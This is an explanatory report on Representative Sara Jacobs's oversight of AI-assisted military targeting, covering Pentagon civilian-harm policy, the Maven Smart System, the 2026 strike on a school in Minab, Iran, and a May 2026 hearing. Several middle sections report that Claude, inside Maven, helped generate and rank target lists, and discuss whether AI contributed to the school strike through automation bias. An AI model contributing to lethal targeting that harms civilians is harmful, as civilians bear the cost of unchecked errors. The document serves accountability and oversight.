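# Sara Jacobs on AI-enabled targeting, civilian harm and accountability in military operations

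## Jacobs's work on civilian harm before the Iran war

Sara Jacobs is a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives from San Diego, California. She sits on the House Armed Services Committee, which drafts the House version of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets US defence policy. She also founded and co-chairs the Protection of Civilians in Conflict Caucus. During the 2026 war with Iran, she questioned the Pentagon about its use of artificial intelligence to help choose targets. Those questions grew out of several years of work on how the US military avoids killing civilians and how it answers for the deaths it causes.

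Debates about AI and targeting involve two kinds of technology, which are subject to different rules. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action, such as a drone that finds a radar on its own and dives into it. An AI decision-support system is software that analyses data and suggests targets, weapons or plans to people, who make the final decision. A program that ranks two hundred buildings for an officer to approve is decision support, even if the officer approves each one in seconds.

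The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. With some exceptions, senior officials must also approve such weapons before they enter formal development or are fielded, according to DefenseScoop's *House lawmakers want DOD to create a process for reporting and retiring irresponsible AI* (2023). Software that only recommends targets does not need that approval, which is why lawmakers proposed in 2026 to extend the directive to mission planning and target selection, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. When the military uses such software, much of the protection for civilians therefore comes from the ordinary checks on human targeting decisions and from inquiries after a bad strike. Jacobs had been working on those checks since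 at least 2022.

### The action plan of 2022

Congress first required the Pentagon to write a policy on civilian harm in 2018, through section 936 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2019, according to Just Security, an online journal of law and security. Wider reform followed a drone strike in Kabul on August 29, 2021 that killed the aid worker Zemari Ahmadi and nine others, seven of them children. ProPublica reported in July 2026 that the Pentagon acted because of that strike and a New York Times investigation into deaths from US airstrikes. Lloyd Austin, then Secretary of Defense, ordered a plan for the reform in January 2022 and released it that August.

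The result was the Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan* (CHMR Action Plan, 2022), which drew on nine earlier studies and set out 11 objectives and 133 actions to complete by the end of September 2025. Jacobs pressed the Pentagon as an outside critic and later held it to what the plan promised.

Its drafters started from two weaknesses. Targeting staffs had studied the enemy closely and the surrounding civilians much less. They had also misidentified people and buildings, sometimes because of confirmation bias, the habit of reading new evidence as support for what one already believes. The remedy was largely a matter of hiring people whose job was to notice such things:

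- The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, with about 30 staff at first and 50 to 70 later, would train and advise the commands and keep the record of past incidents.
- More than 40 commands and headquarters would each get a response officer to bring civilian protection into planning.
- "Civilian environment teams" would study how an operation might affect the population and the services it depends on, including knock-on effects. The long-term staffing for each combatant command was four people, for example an intelligence analyst, a specialist in the local population, a civil engineer and an urban planner.
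- Red teams would argue against the targeting staff's conclusions before a strike.
- Civilian harm assessment cells would collect and examine reports of deaths afterwards.

One action in the plan called for a report on technologies, including machine learning, that could reduce harm to civilians. But the human checks matter just as much when software has nominated the target. A red team still needs to ask why planners think a building is a barracks, whether an analyst or a program put it on the list.

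### From a report of deaths to amends

Austin approved the Department of Defense's standing policy, Instruction 3000.17, *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response*, in December 2023. It lays out a sequence of steps that begins when anyone, inside or outside the military, reports that a US operation may have killed or injured civilians.

The assessment cell gathers the basic facts: date, time, place, and any sign that US forces were responsible. Reviewers then compare the report with the command's records of its own operations. If they find no matching operation, they can recommend closing the case. Otherwise, people who had no direct part in the operation carry out an assessment, using all reasonably available information, including evidence from aid groups, local sources and social media. They decide whether US forces "more likely than not" caused the harm, a deliberately modest standard that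 they can meet without examining imagery. If they find casualties, they estimate how many people were killed and injured and explain how the harm happened. New information that could change the result reopens the case.

Commanders may separately order a fuller command investigation to settle open questions or look into possible misconduct. If there is credible evidence that a crime caused the harm, the assessment stops and the matter goes to military criminal investigators. A finding that civilians died does not by itself mean that anyone broke the law of war.

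The last step is making amends. Under the Instruction, the Pentagon is to acknowledge harm, express condolences and help address the direct effects of that harm, as far as conditions and strategic objectives permit. Possible responses in the Action Plan include payments, medical care, repairs, clearing unexploded ordnance and local commemorations.

One weakness is that the regional commander whose forces carried out a strike, or that commander's delegate, approves the assessment of it. Another is that the Instruction creates no right that a survivor could enforce in court, so a family with a well-founded claim still depends on somebody in the command deciding to respond.

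Congress wrote only part of this system into law. Section 936 requires a senior civilian official to develop the civilian casualty policy and oversee compliance with it, and the policy must give the public a way to submit allegations. A second provision, passed in December 2022 and now section 184 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, requires the Secretary of Defense to operate the Center of Excellence. It lists nine purposes for the Center, including keeping a repository of information on civilian harm, and requires an annual public report, but it sets no minimum staff or budget. The civilian environment teams and red teams came from the Pentagon's own plan, which a later Secretary could rewrite without a vote in Congress.

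### Letters, bills and an early AI proposal

Jacobs's most detailed work in these years was on the Law of War Manual, the Pentagon's authoritative statement of the legal rules its forces follow. At a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing in March 2022, she asked for a review of the manual, and Caroline Krass, the Pentagon's general counsel, agreed. On February 14, 2023, Jacobs and Senator Dick Durbin of Illinois sent Krass a list of what they thought was wrong with it, which Jacobs's office published in *Rep. Sara Jacobs, Sen. Dick Durbin Push DoD to Address Areas of Concern* (2023).

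Jacobs and Durbin first objected to the manual's statement that "no legal presumption of civilian status exists for persons or objects." They wrote that under customary international law, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. They argued that the manual's position made mistaken attacks more likely, and cited the Kabul strike as an example of misidentification. They also objected to the manual's call for "feasible precautions" where the accepted standard was "all feasible precautions." Under the weaker wording, a commander could take one precaution and skip others that were just as practical. A third disputed passage suggested that civilians doing "war-sustaining" work, such as running an oil refinery that generates revenue, might be lawful targets. The two lawmakers also asked for an outside advisory panel.

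In July 2023, the Pentagon revised its manual to tell commanders to presume that people and objects are protected from attack unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. This change met the first complaint, the one most clearly relevant to AI, because the presumption governs what an officer should do when software flags a building but the evidence is weak.

The same month, Jacobs joined Senators Elizabeth Warren and Chris Van Hollen in questioning a strike in Syria that May. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, had said it targeted a senior al-Qaeda leader. According to the lawmakers' letter, it then waited two weeks to open a preliminary inquiry despite credible reports that the dead man was a civilian (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Warren, Van Hollen Call on DoD to Release Information on Possible Civilian Casualty*, 2023).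 The three suspected confirmation bias in the choice of target and the reluctance to consider outside evidence. This is closely related to the later concern about automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

In July 2023 Jacobs introduced the Civilian Harm Review and Reassessment Act, which would require the Pentagon to re-examine allegations going back to 2011 and make amends where necessary. With Representative Jason Crow of Colorado she wrote a provision of the 2024 NDAA that requires the director of national intelligence to notify Congress when a third party uses US intelligence and civilians die as a result. Her efforts also led the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, to review whether the military's training on civilian harm works. The GAO's report was due by March 1, 2024.

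Jacobs first proposed a way to deal with faulty military AI in June 2023, nearly three years before the Iran war. Her amendment to the NDAA for fiscal 2024 would have required the Pentagon to set criteria for judging whether an AI system was "functioning responsibly", and to create a process to identify, correct or retire systems that were not. It would also have given service members a formal way to report errors and biases, including in combat. The Pentagon would have had 120 days to begin, and would then have reported to Congress on the effects. DefenseScoop reported that the Armed Services Committee had approved the amendment, but the bill still had to pass the full House and survive negotiation with the Senate. Jacobs returned to the idea in 2026 with an AI incident-reporting programme, which her office described in *Rep. Sara Jacobs Introduces Bipartisan Legislation to Address AI Weaknesses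 and Failures* (2026).

### A drone strike in Somalia

In January 2024, Jacobs took up the case of a US drone strike in Somalia, in which accountability failed even though there was no dispute about AI. The strike, on April 1, 2018, killed at least three civilians, and possibly five. Among the dead were Luul Dahir Mohamed, who was 22, and her daughter Mariam Shilow Muse, who was 4. A military investigation acknowledged that a woman and a child had died but concluded that their identities might never be known.

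According to The Intercept's *Rep. Sara Jacobs Urges Pentagon to Make Amends to Family of Drone Strike Victims*, a reporter travelled to Somalia and spoke with seven of the victims' relatives. The family had been trying to reach the US government for more than five years, including through the online portal that US Africa Command runs for this purpose, but nobody had answered. In December 2023, 14 Somali and 10 international organisations wrote to Austin asking for compensation. Jacobs then called on the Pentagon to acknowledge the deaths to the family and make amends immediately, citing its commitments under the Action Plan. At that point the family had received neither an apology nor a payment.

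The process failed after the military had admitted the harm. The command knew of two deaths and the family knew the names, but no one connected them. Instruction 3000.17, issued days before Jacobs spoke, provides for contact with outside sources and for reopening a case on new information. But the Action Plan had no clear mechanism for older deaths, which is the gap her 2023 bill was meant to close. Neither better targeting software nor a ban on it would have helped this family, who needed an official with the duty and the time to reply.

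### The cuts since 2025

In February 2025, soon after Pete Hegseth became Secretary of Defense, the Pentagon began moving to dismantle the programme built to supply such officials. Its acting policy chief and the Secretary of the Army each drew up options to abolish the Center of Excellence or shrink it sharply. The Army also proposed scrapping the Action Plan and Instruction 3000.17. In May the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal section 184, and in June it proposed a budget that cut the programme's funding and posts. Hegseth had announced no decision on the proposals by April 2026, but much of the work had stopped anyway, according to a May 13, 2026 evaluation by the Department of Defense Inspector General (2026).

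The inspectors judged that by February 2025 the Pentagon had mostly completed 7 of the 11 objectives and partly completed the other 4 (an appendix to their report gives 6 and 5). By the deadline it had fully completed none, and they rated all 11 "at risk". The February scores were generous, because an objective counted as mostly complete once more than half of its actions were complete or mostly complete, and an action could count as mostly complete while many of the offices responsible for it were still only on track.

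Some of the problems predated Hegseth. At least 14 Pentagon components had struggled to hire qualified people, and the steering committee did not settle who was responsible for each action until December 2024, more than two years into the effort. The committee then stopped meeting. The problems became much more serious in 2025. By March, one combatant command had shed most of its civilian harm staff and duties. The Army stopped paying for red-team instructors and for the database meant to hold every report and assessment of civilian harm. The database was due on October 1, 2025, but user testing had found serious problems with it. The Center was relying on it for three of its nine statutory purposes.

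The evaluation doesn't say how many staff were lost in total. Current and former staff told ProPublica that the cuts had reached about 90 per cent by the time of the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on February 28, 2026. The Center's former chief of harm assessments called the inspectors' report a "whitewash", according to The Intercept (2026).

Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, gave the Pentagon's formal reply in a December 2025 memorandum printed with the evaluation. He wrote that the Pentagon had met its duty on policy by designating the senior civilian official, and its duty on the Center because the Center still had full-time staff. He rejected the recommendation to draw up a plan for complying with the two laws, and said the Center and the policy should reflect the current leadership's priorities. A review of the Center was due by the end of January 2026 and a review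 of the policy by the end of the year. The Joint Staff, which supports the country's top military officers, also said the Pentagon already complied with federal law.

Colby has some basis for his argument about the Center, because section 184 does not say how large it must be. But the statute also lists the Center's purposes, which weakens his argument, because a reduced Center without its main tool will struggle to fulfill them. His argument about the policy is poor. Appointing an official is only the law's first requirement, and the Department of Defense Inspector General pointed out that the official must then oversee compliance. The Inspector General's office left both of its recommendations open and unresolved.

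It is much harder to say whether the cuts led to more deaths. Staff who had worked on the programme told ProPublica that nobody could know whether a stronger team would have prevented deaths in Yemen or Iran. In March 2024, GAO's *Civilian Harm* recommended that the Pentagon set performance goals and measures for the Action Plan, after some officials said they did not know what would count as improvement. The Pentagon declined, passing up a chance to find out what the programme was achieving. Military officials did warn the inspectors that losing the staff and money would raise the risk of civilian casualties and failed strikes, and that misidentified targets waste munitions.

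On July 5, 2026, Jacobs and nine other Democrats sent Hegseth 20 questions about the evaluation, in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Jason Crow (2026). They asked how many people still worked on civilian harm, what had happened to $11.6 million that Congress had appropriated with that work in mind, and when Colby's overdue review of the Center would end. They also asked whether Central Command, whose own civilian harm policy was still in staff review in February 2025, had finished that policy before it went to war with Iran a year later. A Pentagon spokesperson told ProPublica that the department would reply to the lawmakers directly.

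## The Iran war, the Minab school strike and the letter of March 2026

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on February 28, 2026. The US campaign, Operation Epic Fury, targeted Iran's missiles, nuclear sites, navy and security forces. The two sides reached a ceasefire on April 7, but hostilities were ongoing at the end of June, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Operation Epic Fury* (2026). That quarterly report to Congress has chapters on resources, American losses and diplomacy, but none on civilian harm.

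On the first morning of the war, at least one missile hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. Twelve days later, Jacobs asked the Pentagon whether AI had identified the school as a target.

### How Maven turns data into a strike

The main AI decision-support system in the campaign was the Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon effort begun in 2017 to sort through drone footage with computer vision. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described the current version at a Palantir conference on March 12. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, combined Stanley's description with other reporting. The process runs roughly like this:

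1. Maven collects radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other data about enemy positions.
2. It merges them into a single picture of the battlefield. Commanders previously had to consult eight or nine separate systems.
3. Users call up lists of possible targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and the software ranks them by strategic importance.
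4. For a given target, Maven finds the friendly unit best placed to attack and proposes a plan, including the direction of attack and the munitions.
5. An officer reviews the target and selects a strike package by clicking on the screen.
6. After the attack, the software reviews damage reports and can produce a new target list within minutes.

The formal human decision comes at step 5, but analysts shape the result earlier by writing the intelligence records behind a target, and users do so by choosing what kinds of target to look for. A mistake about what a building is will usually be easier to catch at that stage than at step 5, when the officer sees a ranked target with a plan already attached. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London think tank, warned that because of automation bias, approval "could end up just being a mere formality". Maven still counts as decision support rather than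 an autonomous weapon because a person makes the choice.

### Its use in Iran

According to a White House count of April 8, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. These included more than 2,000 command-and-control sites and 1,500 air defence targets. Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports that US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The White House described all the targets as legitimate. The monitoring group Human Rights Activists in Iran counted at least 1,701 civilian deaths through April 7, a figure that Representative Yassamin Ansari cited in a letter (Office of Rep. Ansari, 2026).

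Central Command confirmed to reporters in early March that it was using a range of AI tools to manage the data for its operations. In a video briefing on March 11, Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads the command, said these systems "help us sift through vast amounts of data in seconds" so that leaders could decide faster than the enemy could react. Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School* paraphrases Cooper as also insisting that humans gave the approval. That assurance leaves open how long those people had to decide and what evidence they looked at.

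Most details about which software did what come from anonymous sources and press accounts. Five people told The Washington Post (2026) that US and Israeli forces were using Maven. Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic, had been part of Maven since late 2024, according to Klare, and helped users generate and rank target lists. The Decoder relayed a report that Claude, working inside Maven, had suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. US forces hit about that many targets that day, but they were not necessarily the same ones, and Cooper claimed far less in his public remarks. By May the Pentagon had barred Anthropic from supplying the military for refusing to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and had recruited OpenAI and others to replace it.

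### The strike on the school

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood less than 100 yards from a naval installation of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC). The building had once been inside the installation's perimeter. Amnesty International analyzed satellite images and found that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016, Air Force Times reported. By 2026 the school had its own website and was active on social media.

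Two US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit it while classes were on, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). The Associated Press (2026) was more cautious in July, writing of "at least one" US missile and noting that the number of munitions and the full list of the dead were still unknown. The published death tolls differ:

- The Minab prosecutor's final count is 156, as Crust News reported: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. A United Nations fact-finding mission gave a toll of at least 156, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026).
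- NPR reported at least 165 civilian deaths in March, in a story carried by Michigan Public (2026).
- Iran's ambassador to the UN said at least 175, according to The Independent's *Old intelligence and AI?* (2026). Jacobs and her colleagues used the same number.
- Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults, or 182 people.

The prosecutor's figure is the most detailed, though it also comes from an Iranian official. Accounts differ most on how many children died. Most coverage calls the building a girls' school, but the prosecutor counted 73 boys and 47 girls among the dead pupils.

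President Trump at first blamed Iran for the strike. On March 11, the New York Times reported that a preliminary Pentagon inquiry had found the United States at fault, probably because of outdated targeting data. A US official and a person familiar with the targeting confirmed to The Washington Post that the evidence pointed to US forces. The coordinates came from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), whose database still showed the building as belonging to the IRGC compound. The Decoder reported that an analyst had noted that the site was a school, but that the note never reached the targeting database.

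The UN mission concluded in September that the United States had deliberately aimed at the building without properly verifying what it was. It found "reasonable grounds" to believe that this was the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, and described the US state of mind as recklessness, according to Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026), an article for Antiwar.com. The State Department said it did not consider the report credible. If the mission is right about the aim point, the missile hit the building its planners chose, and their mistake was about what the building was.

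### The unpublished investigation

Within a week of the strike, the military had finished the first two stages of its battle damage assessment, the standard check on what a weapon hit. Both indicated that the United States was responsible, Cohen reported in the July CNN article *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. DIA analysts usually carry out the third stage, a full review of the satellite images and other intelligence, but three sources told CNN that nobody had ordered it.

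A US official gave CNN a different explanation. The Pentagon had opened an independent investigation under a general from outside Central Command, and the official said this was meant to replace the third stage. But one of CNN's sources said both could have gone ahead at once. Either way, the Pentagon did not have a second body of analysis that investigators could have used as evidence.

The general submitted findings to Central Command in April, where they remained. The US official said the delay was needed to examine failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. On May 19 Cooper told Congress that the investigation was "coming to an end", as Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) reported. Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, objected that 80 days had passed without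 the Pentagon taking responsibility. Cooper answered that the case was unusually complex because the school was "located on an active IRGC cruise missile base", according to a Reuters story carried by Al-Monitor (2026). But archived copies of the school's website show it next to the compound, and the wall had stood for about a decade. The nearby base could explain planners' interest in the area, but not why they aimed at the school.

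Senators tried in June to block Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon handed over the investigation (ABC News, *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report*, 2026). Asked in July whether he would release it, Trump said, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report." He acknowledged that old intelligence or a US mistake might have been to blame.

In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report until after the midterm elections of November 3. According to Crust News' account of that story, the report had been nearly finished for months and attributed the strike to flawed intelligence, outdated images and an overreliance on AI. As of early December 2026, the Pentagon does not appear to have published the report.

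### What Jacobs asked

Jacobs and 120 other House Democrats wrote to Hegseth on March 12, the day after the Times story. They asked ten questions and requested written answers by March 20 (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Besides the strike, they raised the cuts to civilian harm staff, the firing of top military lawyers in February 2025 and Hegseth's promise of "no stupid rules of engagement".

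In their third question, the lawmakers asked what role AI played in selecting targets, assessing intelligence and making legal determinations. These are different tasks. Software that ranks known missile batteries is selecting targets. Software that labels a building as a barracks is assessing intelligence, and a mistake there can carry through every later step. A legal determination might be a judgement that the expected civilian deaths are not excessive compared with the military advantage, which requires someone to weigh things that a database entry does not settle. Cooper and Stanley spoke publicly about sorting data and planning attacks, but in their reported remarks they did not address AI's role in legal determinations.

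They also asked whether humans review the AI's work "and at what point". The timing matters because a reviewer who sees only a finished strike plan, and not the original images, has to trust someone else's judgment of what the building is.

The letter then asked whether anyone had used AI, including Maven, to identify the Minab school as a target and, if so, whether a human had verified that the target was accurate. "Verify" is a well-chosen word, since an officer can approve a target without checking it. But asking only whether AI identified the school leaves a gap. If an analyst had put the building in the database years ago, and Maven had later displayed it, ranked it and matched it with a missile, the Pentagon could truthfully answer that AI had not identified the school. It would then not have to answer the question about human verification. It would have been better to ask whether Maven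 had handled the target at any stage and, whatever the answer, whether a human had verified it.

Other questions partly close this gap. The first asked what the target was and what steps the military had considered to prevent civilian harm. The sixth asked how the Pentagon selects and reviews targets, whether it had used red teams and civilian environment teams, and how many people worked on civilian harm in the operation. These checks from the 2022 plan link the AI question to Jacobs's earlier work, because someone has to check whether a building on a quickly produced target list has become a school.

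The lawmakers also asked about lessons learned and "post-harm responses to civilians", and whether Iranians could report deaths in Persian, Kurdish and other languages. Access to reporting was a practical concern because a Somali family had waited years for a reply through a US reporting portal. Ansari asked directly about amends for victims in her own letter of April 20.

The Pentagon replied briefly that Central Command had opened an investigation, had appointed an officer from outside its chain of command, and would share the results with Congress when the work was complete. Jacobs and other Democrats quoted the reply, without giving its date, in a follow-up letter of October 8 published by the Office of Rep. Crow (2026), and called it a refusal to provide any answers. An open investigation is a fair reason to withhold who approved the Minab target, but a poor reason to withhold how many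 civilian harm staff were working or whether a Persian-language reporting channel existed. In the October letter, the Democrats asked when the findings would be released and what had changed in targeting since the strike, but none of their six questions mentioned AI.

### Was AI to blame?

The claim that an AI system itself made the mistake has the least evidence. Officials told the New York Times in March that the error was "unlikely to have been the result of new technology" and blamed human error. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign who also blamed people. An analysis described in heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* found that a chatbot such as Claude had apparently played no decisive role in choosing the target. Klare, however, wrote that the school had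 ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Klare attributed this to Central Command's preliminary assessment, but other accounts of that assessment do not include it, and Klare's own article calls AI's role "unclear".

The reported finding of "overreliance on AI" deserves more weight than the statements of officials who played down the role of technology, because it supposedly comes from the completed investigation, while they spoke within two weeks of the strike. But the finding is second-hand and unexplained, and it does not necessarily mean that the software malfunctioned. Maven may have accurately displayed the DIA's outdated entry to officers who assumed that somebody had checked it because it was on the screen, which would be a case of automation bias.

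The stale database is the best-supported explanation, backed by several news organisations' sources. Accounts differ on whether reviewers could have caught the error. Some people argue that any process would have inherited it, and Albergotti's sources said that reviewers working from the old data would have had no reason to doubt the target. But CNN's sources said that the databases carried warnings that intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date, and that senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" in the rush to supply targets at the start of the war. If so, reviewers had a reason to doubt the target, and a slower process might have caught the mistake. Anyone who checked could also have found the school's website. Some targeting experts think more automation would help, for example by comparing each target with a service like Google Maps and sending mismatches to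 a person.

The staff shortage could also be part of the explanation. By October, Central Command's civilian harm staff had reportedly fallen from more than ten to one full-time person, and the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence from more than thirty to seven. Part of their job was to know where schools were. However, the database error was years old and had gone uncorrected even when the programme was better staffed. More specialists might not have helped if commanders were prepared to override their warnings. Even the old team could have closely examined only a fraction of the first day's 1,000 targets, unless it had done most of the work before the war.

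The most likely account is therefore an old intelligence error that commanders failed to check in a hurry, with AI possibly adding to the speed and to their confidence. Several records could confirm or overturn it:

- Maven's logs and earlier target lists would show when the school became a target, and whether a person or a program nominated it.
- A copy of what the reviewers saw would show whether Maven displayed the age of the intelligence and the warnings attached to it.
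- Approval records would show who reviewed the target, for how long, and whether any civilian harm specialist took part.
- A check of other targets drawn from equally old entries would show how often reviewers caught such errors, and whether they caught fewer after the staff cuts.

The Pentagon has published none of these. The public has satellite images, the school's website, officials' general remarks about AI, and leaks about the rest.

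## Questions to Pentagon officials, March to May 2026

The Pentagon's short reply to the March letter did not answer the questions about AI. Jacobs got fuller answers on May 14, 2026, at a hearing of the House Armed Services subcommittee on cyber, information technologies and innovation. She asked Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, which rules apply to software that helps choose targets and whether the Pentagon considers civilian harm when it designs and tests that software.

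Jacobs had told NBC News in March that AI tools were not fully reliable. They could "fail in subtle ways", she said, but operators still trusted them too much. She called for strict guardrails and a human in the loop for every decision to use lethal force. Anzalone (2026), in *Department of War Using Palantir AI to Pick Targets in Iran*, quotes the remark and adds that none of the members of Congress who spoke to NBC wanted to stop the Pentagon from using AI in targeting. Also in March, the leaders of Jacobs's committee said they had no clear picture of how the military was using AI in Iran, according to NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used*.

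On March 5 Jacobs also questioned Michael Duffey, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, about the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon wanted its vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, and Anthropic had refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance. If suppliers cannot set limits, the only limits left are the law and the Pentagon's own rules, which Jacobs asked about in May.

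Hegseth gave the Senate Armed Services Committee a general assurance about those rules on April 30. "We follow the law and humans make decisions," he said, according to the Oregon broadcaster KTVZ. "AI is not making lethal decisions." His statement could be true even if officers approved nearly everything the software recommended.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The current version of Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers autonomous weapons and also semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets that a person has selected. For both, it sets requirements such as these:

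- Designers must leave the people who command and operate the weapon room for "appropriate levels of human judgment".
- The military must test the hardware and software in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts.
- A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that its commander intended. Otherwise it must break off or get further input from the operator.
- Trained operators must be able to understand the controls and see the system's status. The relevant staff must be able to audit and explain its technology and data sources.

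Most new autonomous weapons go through a senior review by three officials before formal development and another before fielding. Michael holds one of the three posts in the first review, and Duffey holds one in the second. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are some defensive systems, such as those that intercept missiles aimed at a base while an operator supervises.

Breaking Defense reported that Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who worked on the directive's 2023 update, told reporters when it came out that the directive bans no particular weapon. It also does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each attack. Craig Martell, who previously held Stanley's job, said in 2024 that it was probably no longer possible to have a human in the loop for every autonomous decision, The Washington Times (2024) reported. Yet NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For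 Debate* reported that a Pentagon official in 2026 cited the directive as maintaining that a human operator "has always been in the loop", but the directive's text does not guarantee this.

Jacobs was concerned about a gap created by a line near the start of the directive, which excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". Maven is a platform for intelligence and planning, so it is exempt from the whole directive, including the testing requirements and the rule on human judgment. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions such as cueing possible targets to an operator and prioritising the selected ones. Maven does similar work for an entire campaign, but the directive does not cover it because the software is not part of a weapon.

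Outsiders can't easily judge how well the directive works, even for weapons. In 2023, Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to tell DefenseScoop which systems had gone through the senior review.

### The hearing of May 14

Stanley opened by crediting Maven and a related data platform with making the pace of the strikes on Iran possible. "What once took days now takes seconds," he said, according to Rev's transcript, *Military Innovation Hearing*. In his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), he added that Maven had more than 50,000 users and that synchronising targeting in Central Command's region now took hours instead of weeks. The statement does not mention civilian casualties, but it says that AI agents on another Pentagon platform give staff guidance on the law of armed conflict.

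Jacobs does not sit on the subcommittee, but the chair allowed her to join the hearing. She spoke last, for about five minutes. She began by saying that Maven helps identify and classify possible targets early in the chain of decisions and can "materially shape the lethal outcomes" even though a person makes the final choice. She then told Stanley that Directive 3000.09 covers only weapon systems and asked which policy ensures human responsibility for decisions to use force.

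Stanley said that a "variety of policies" govern lethal force and that they long predate the Pentagon's use of AI. He said that operational commanders have ultimate responsibility and that the policies are standard practice for them. He did not name any of the policies.

Jacobs then asked why no equivalent directive covered AI in operational decisions. Stanley replied that the decision-making process was already robust and varied with the operation, the region and the objective. He said his office viewed AI "as any other technology" and considered whether it made the military more effective and efficient. He deferred to the Pentagon's policy office on individual policies.

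The variety he described is a good argument against imposing one detailed procedure on every command, but a much weaker one against a general policy, because Directive 3000.09 already sets common requirements for very different weapons, from guided munitions to ship defences. The Pentagon also treats autonomy in weapons differently from other technologies, as its decision to write a separate directive shows.

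Jacobs asked Michael whether the Pentagon was considering changes to the directive, especially any that would weaken oversight of autonomous weapons. Michael said that was a question for the policy office. He expected "all kinds of policies" to change as the Pentagon learned from the war in Ukraine and from AI's successes and failures, so he would not promise that this one would stay the same. "I'm not involved in any change right now," he said.

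Three weeks later, on June 5, President Trump signed a national security memorandum ordering the Pentagon to rewrite the directive. *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) describes the memorandum as ordering a sweeping revision of Biden-era guardrails on military AI. Michael had left open the possibility of a rewrite, so this does not show that he misled Jacobs. But his office has a larger role under the directive than his answer suggested, because it oversees the standards for testing weapons as well as approving them before development. The rewrite was due by early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published it as of early December.

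Finally, Jacobs asked how the Pentagon was taking civilian harm into account in the design, testing and fielding of AI targeting tools. Stanley said that civilian harm was not the responsibility of research and engineering, the part of the Pentagon that includes his office. He said his staff worked closely with the responsible offices so that they understood the technology, but he deferred to his colleagues in policy and in personnel and readiness.

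Jacobs then asked Stanley a narrower question, whether his office considers the risks to civilians at all when it evaluates tools and decides which to bring in. "Every day, Congresswoman," Stanley answered. He said the technology was meant to improve decisions, because "AI by itself makes mistakes, humans by themselves make mistakes." Combining the two, he said, would make decisions faster and better, and so keep collateral damage as low as possible.

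The deferral to the policy office is reasonable on civilian casualty policy, which Stanley's office does not write. It is less convincing on testing, because Directive 3000.09 makes his office responsible for guidance on how to test AI in weapon systems, so it already has to think about what a test should measure. The policy office would need technical help to determine whether a targeting tool leads its users to mistake a school for a barracks. It was also a poor place to send Jacobs for reassurance, given its part in the 2025 proposals against the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence.

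Stanley's claim that people and AI together make better decisions is plausible. Software can compare more images and records than an analyst can, and it does not get tired after 16 hours of drone footage. But he gave Jacobs no error rates, test results or examples. Even an improvement in accuracy might not reduce the total harm. According to Just Security, the 1,000 targets on the first day in Iran were ten times as many as the military could process before Maven. If the software halved the share of mistaken strikes but allowed ten times as many strikes, there would be five times as many mistakes.

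### Whether operators over-trust the software

Taken together, Jacobs's remark in March and her questions in May make an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Software used well before a weapon is fired can shape who lives and dies, even when a person makes the final decision.
2. That person's approval may be a weak check, because operators over-trust such tools.
3. Directive 3000.09 does not cover them, and nothing equivalent does.
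4. Therefore, they need rules of their own.

Stanley's own testimony supports the first premise. If Maven allowed US forces to attack far more targets in far less time, it affected what they hit. Tracing an individual death to the software is much harder. The Independent and the monitoring group Airwars identified Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, as the first known civilian killed in a series of February 2024 strikes in Iraq and Syria that the United States acknowledged carrying out with AI's help. That does not establish that an algorithm proposed the target of the strike that killed him.

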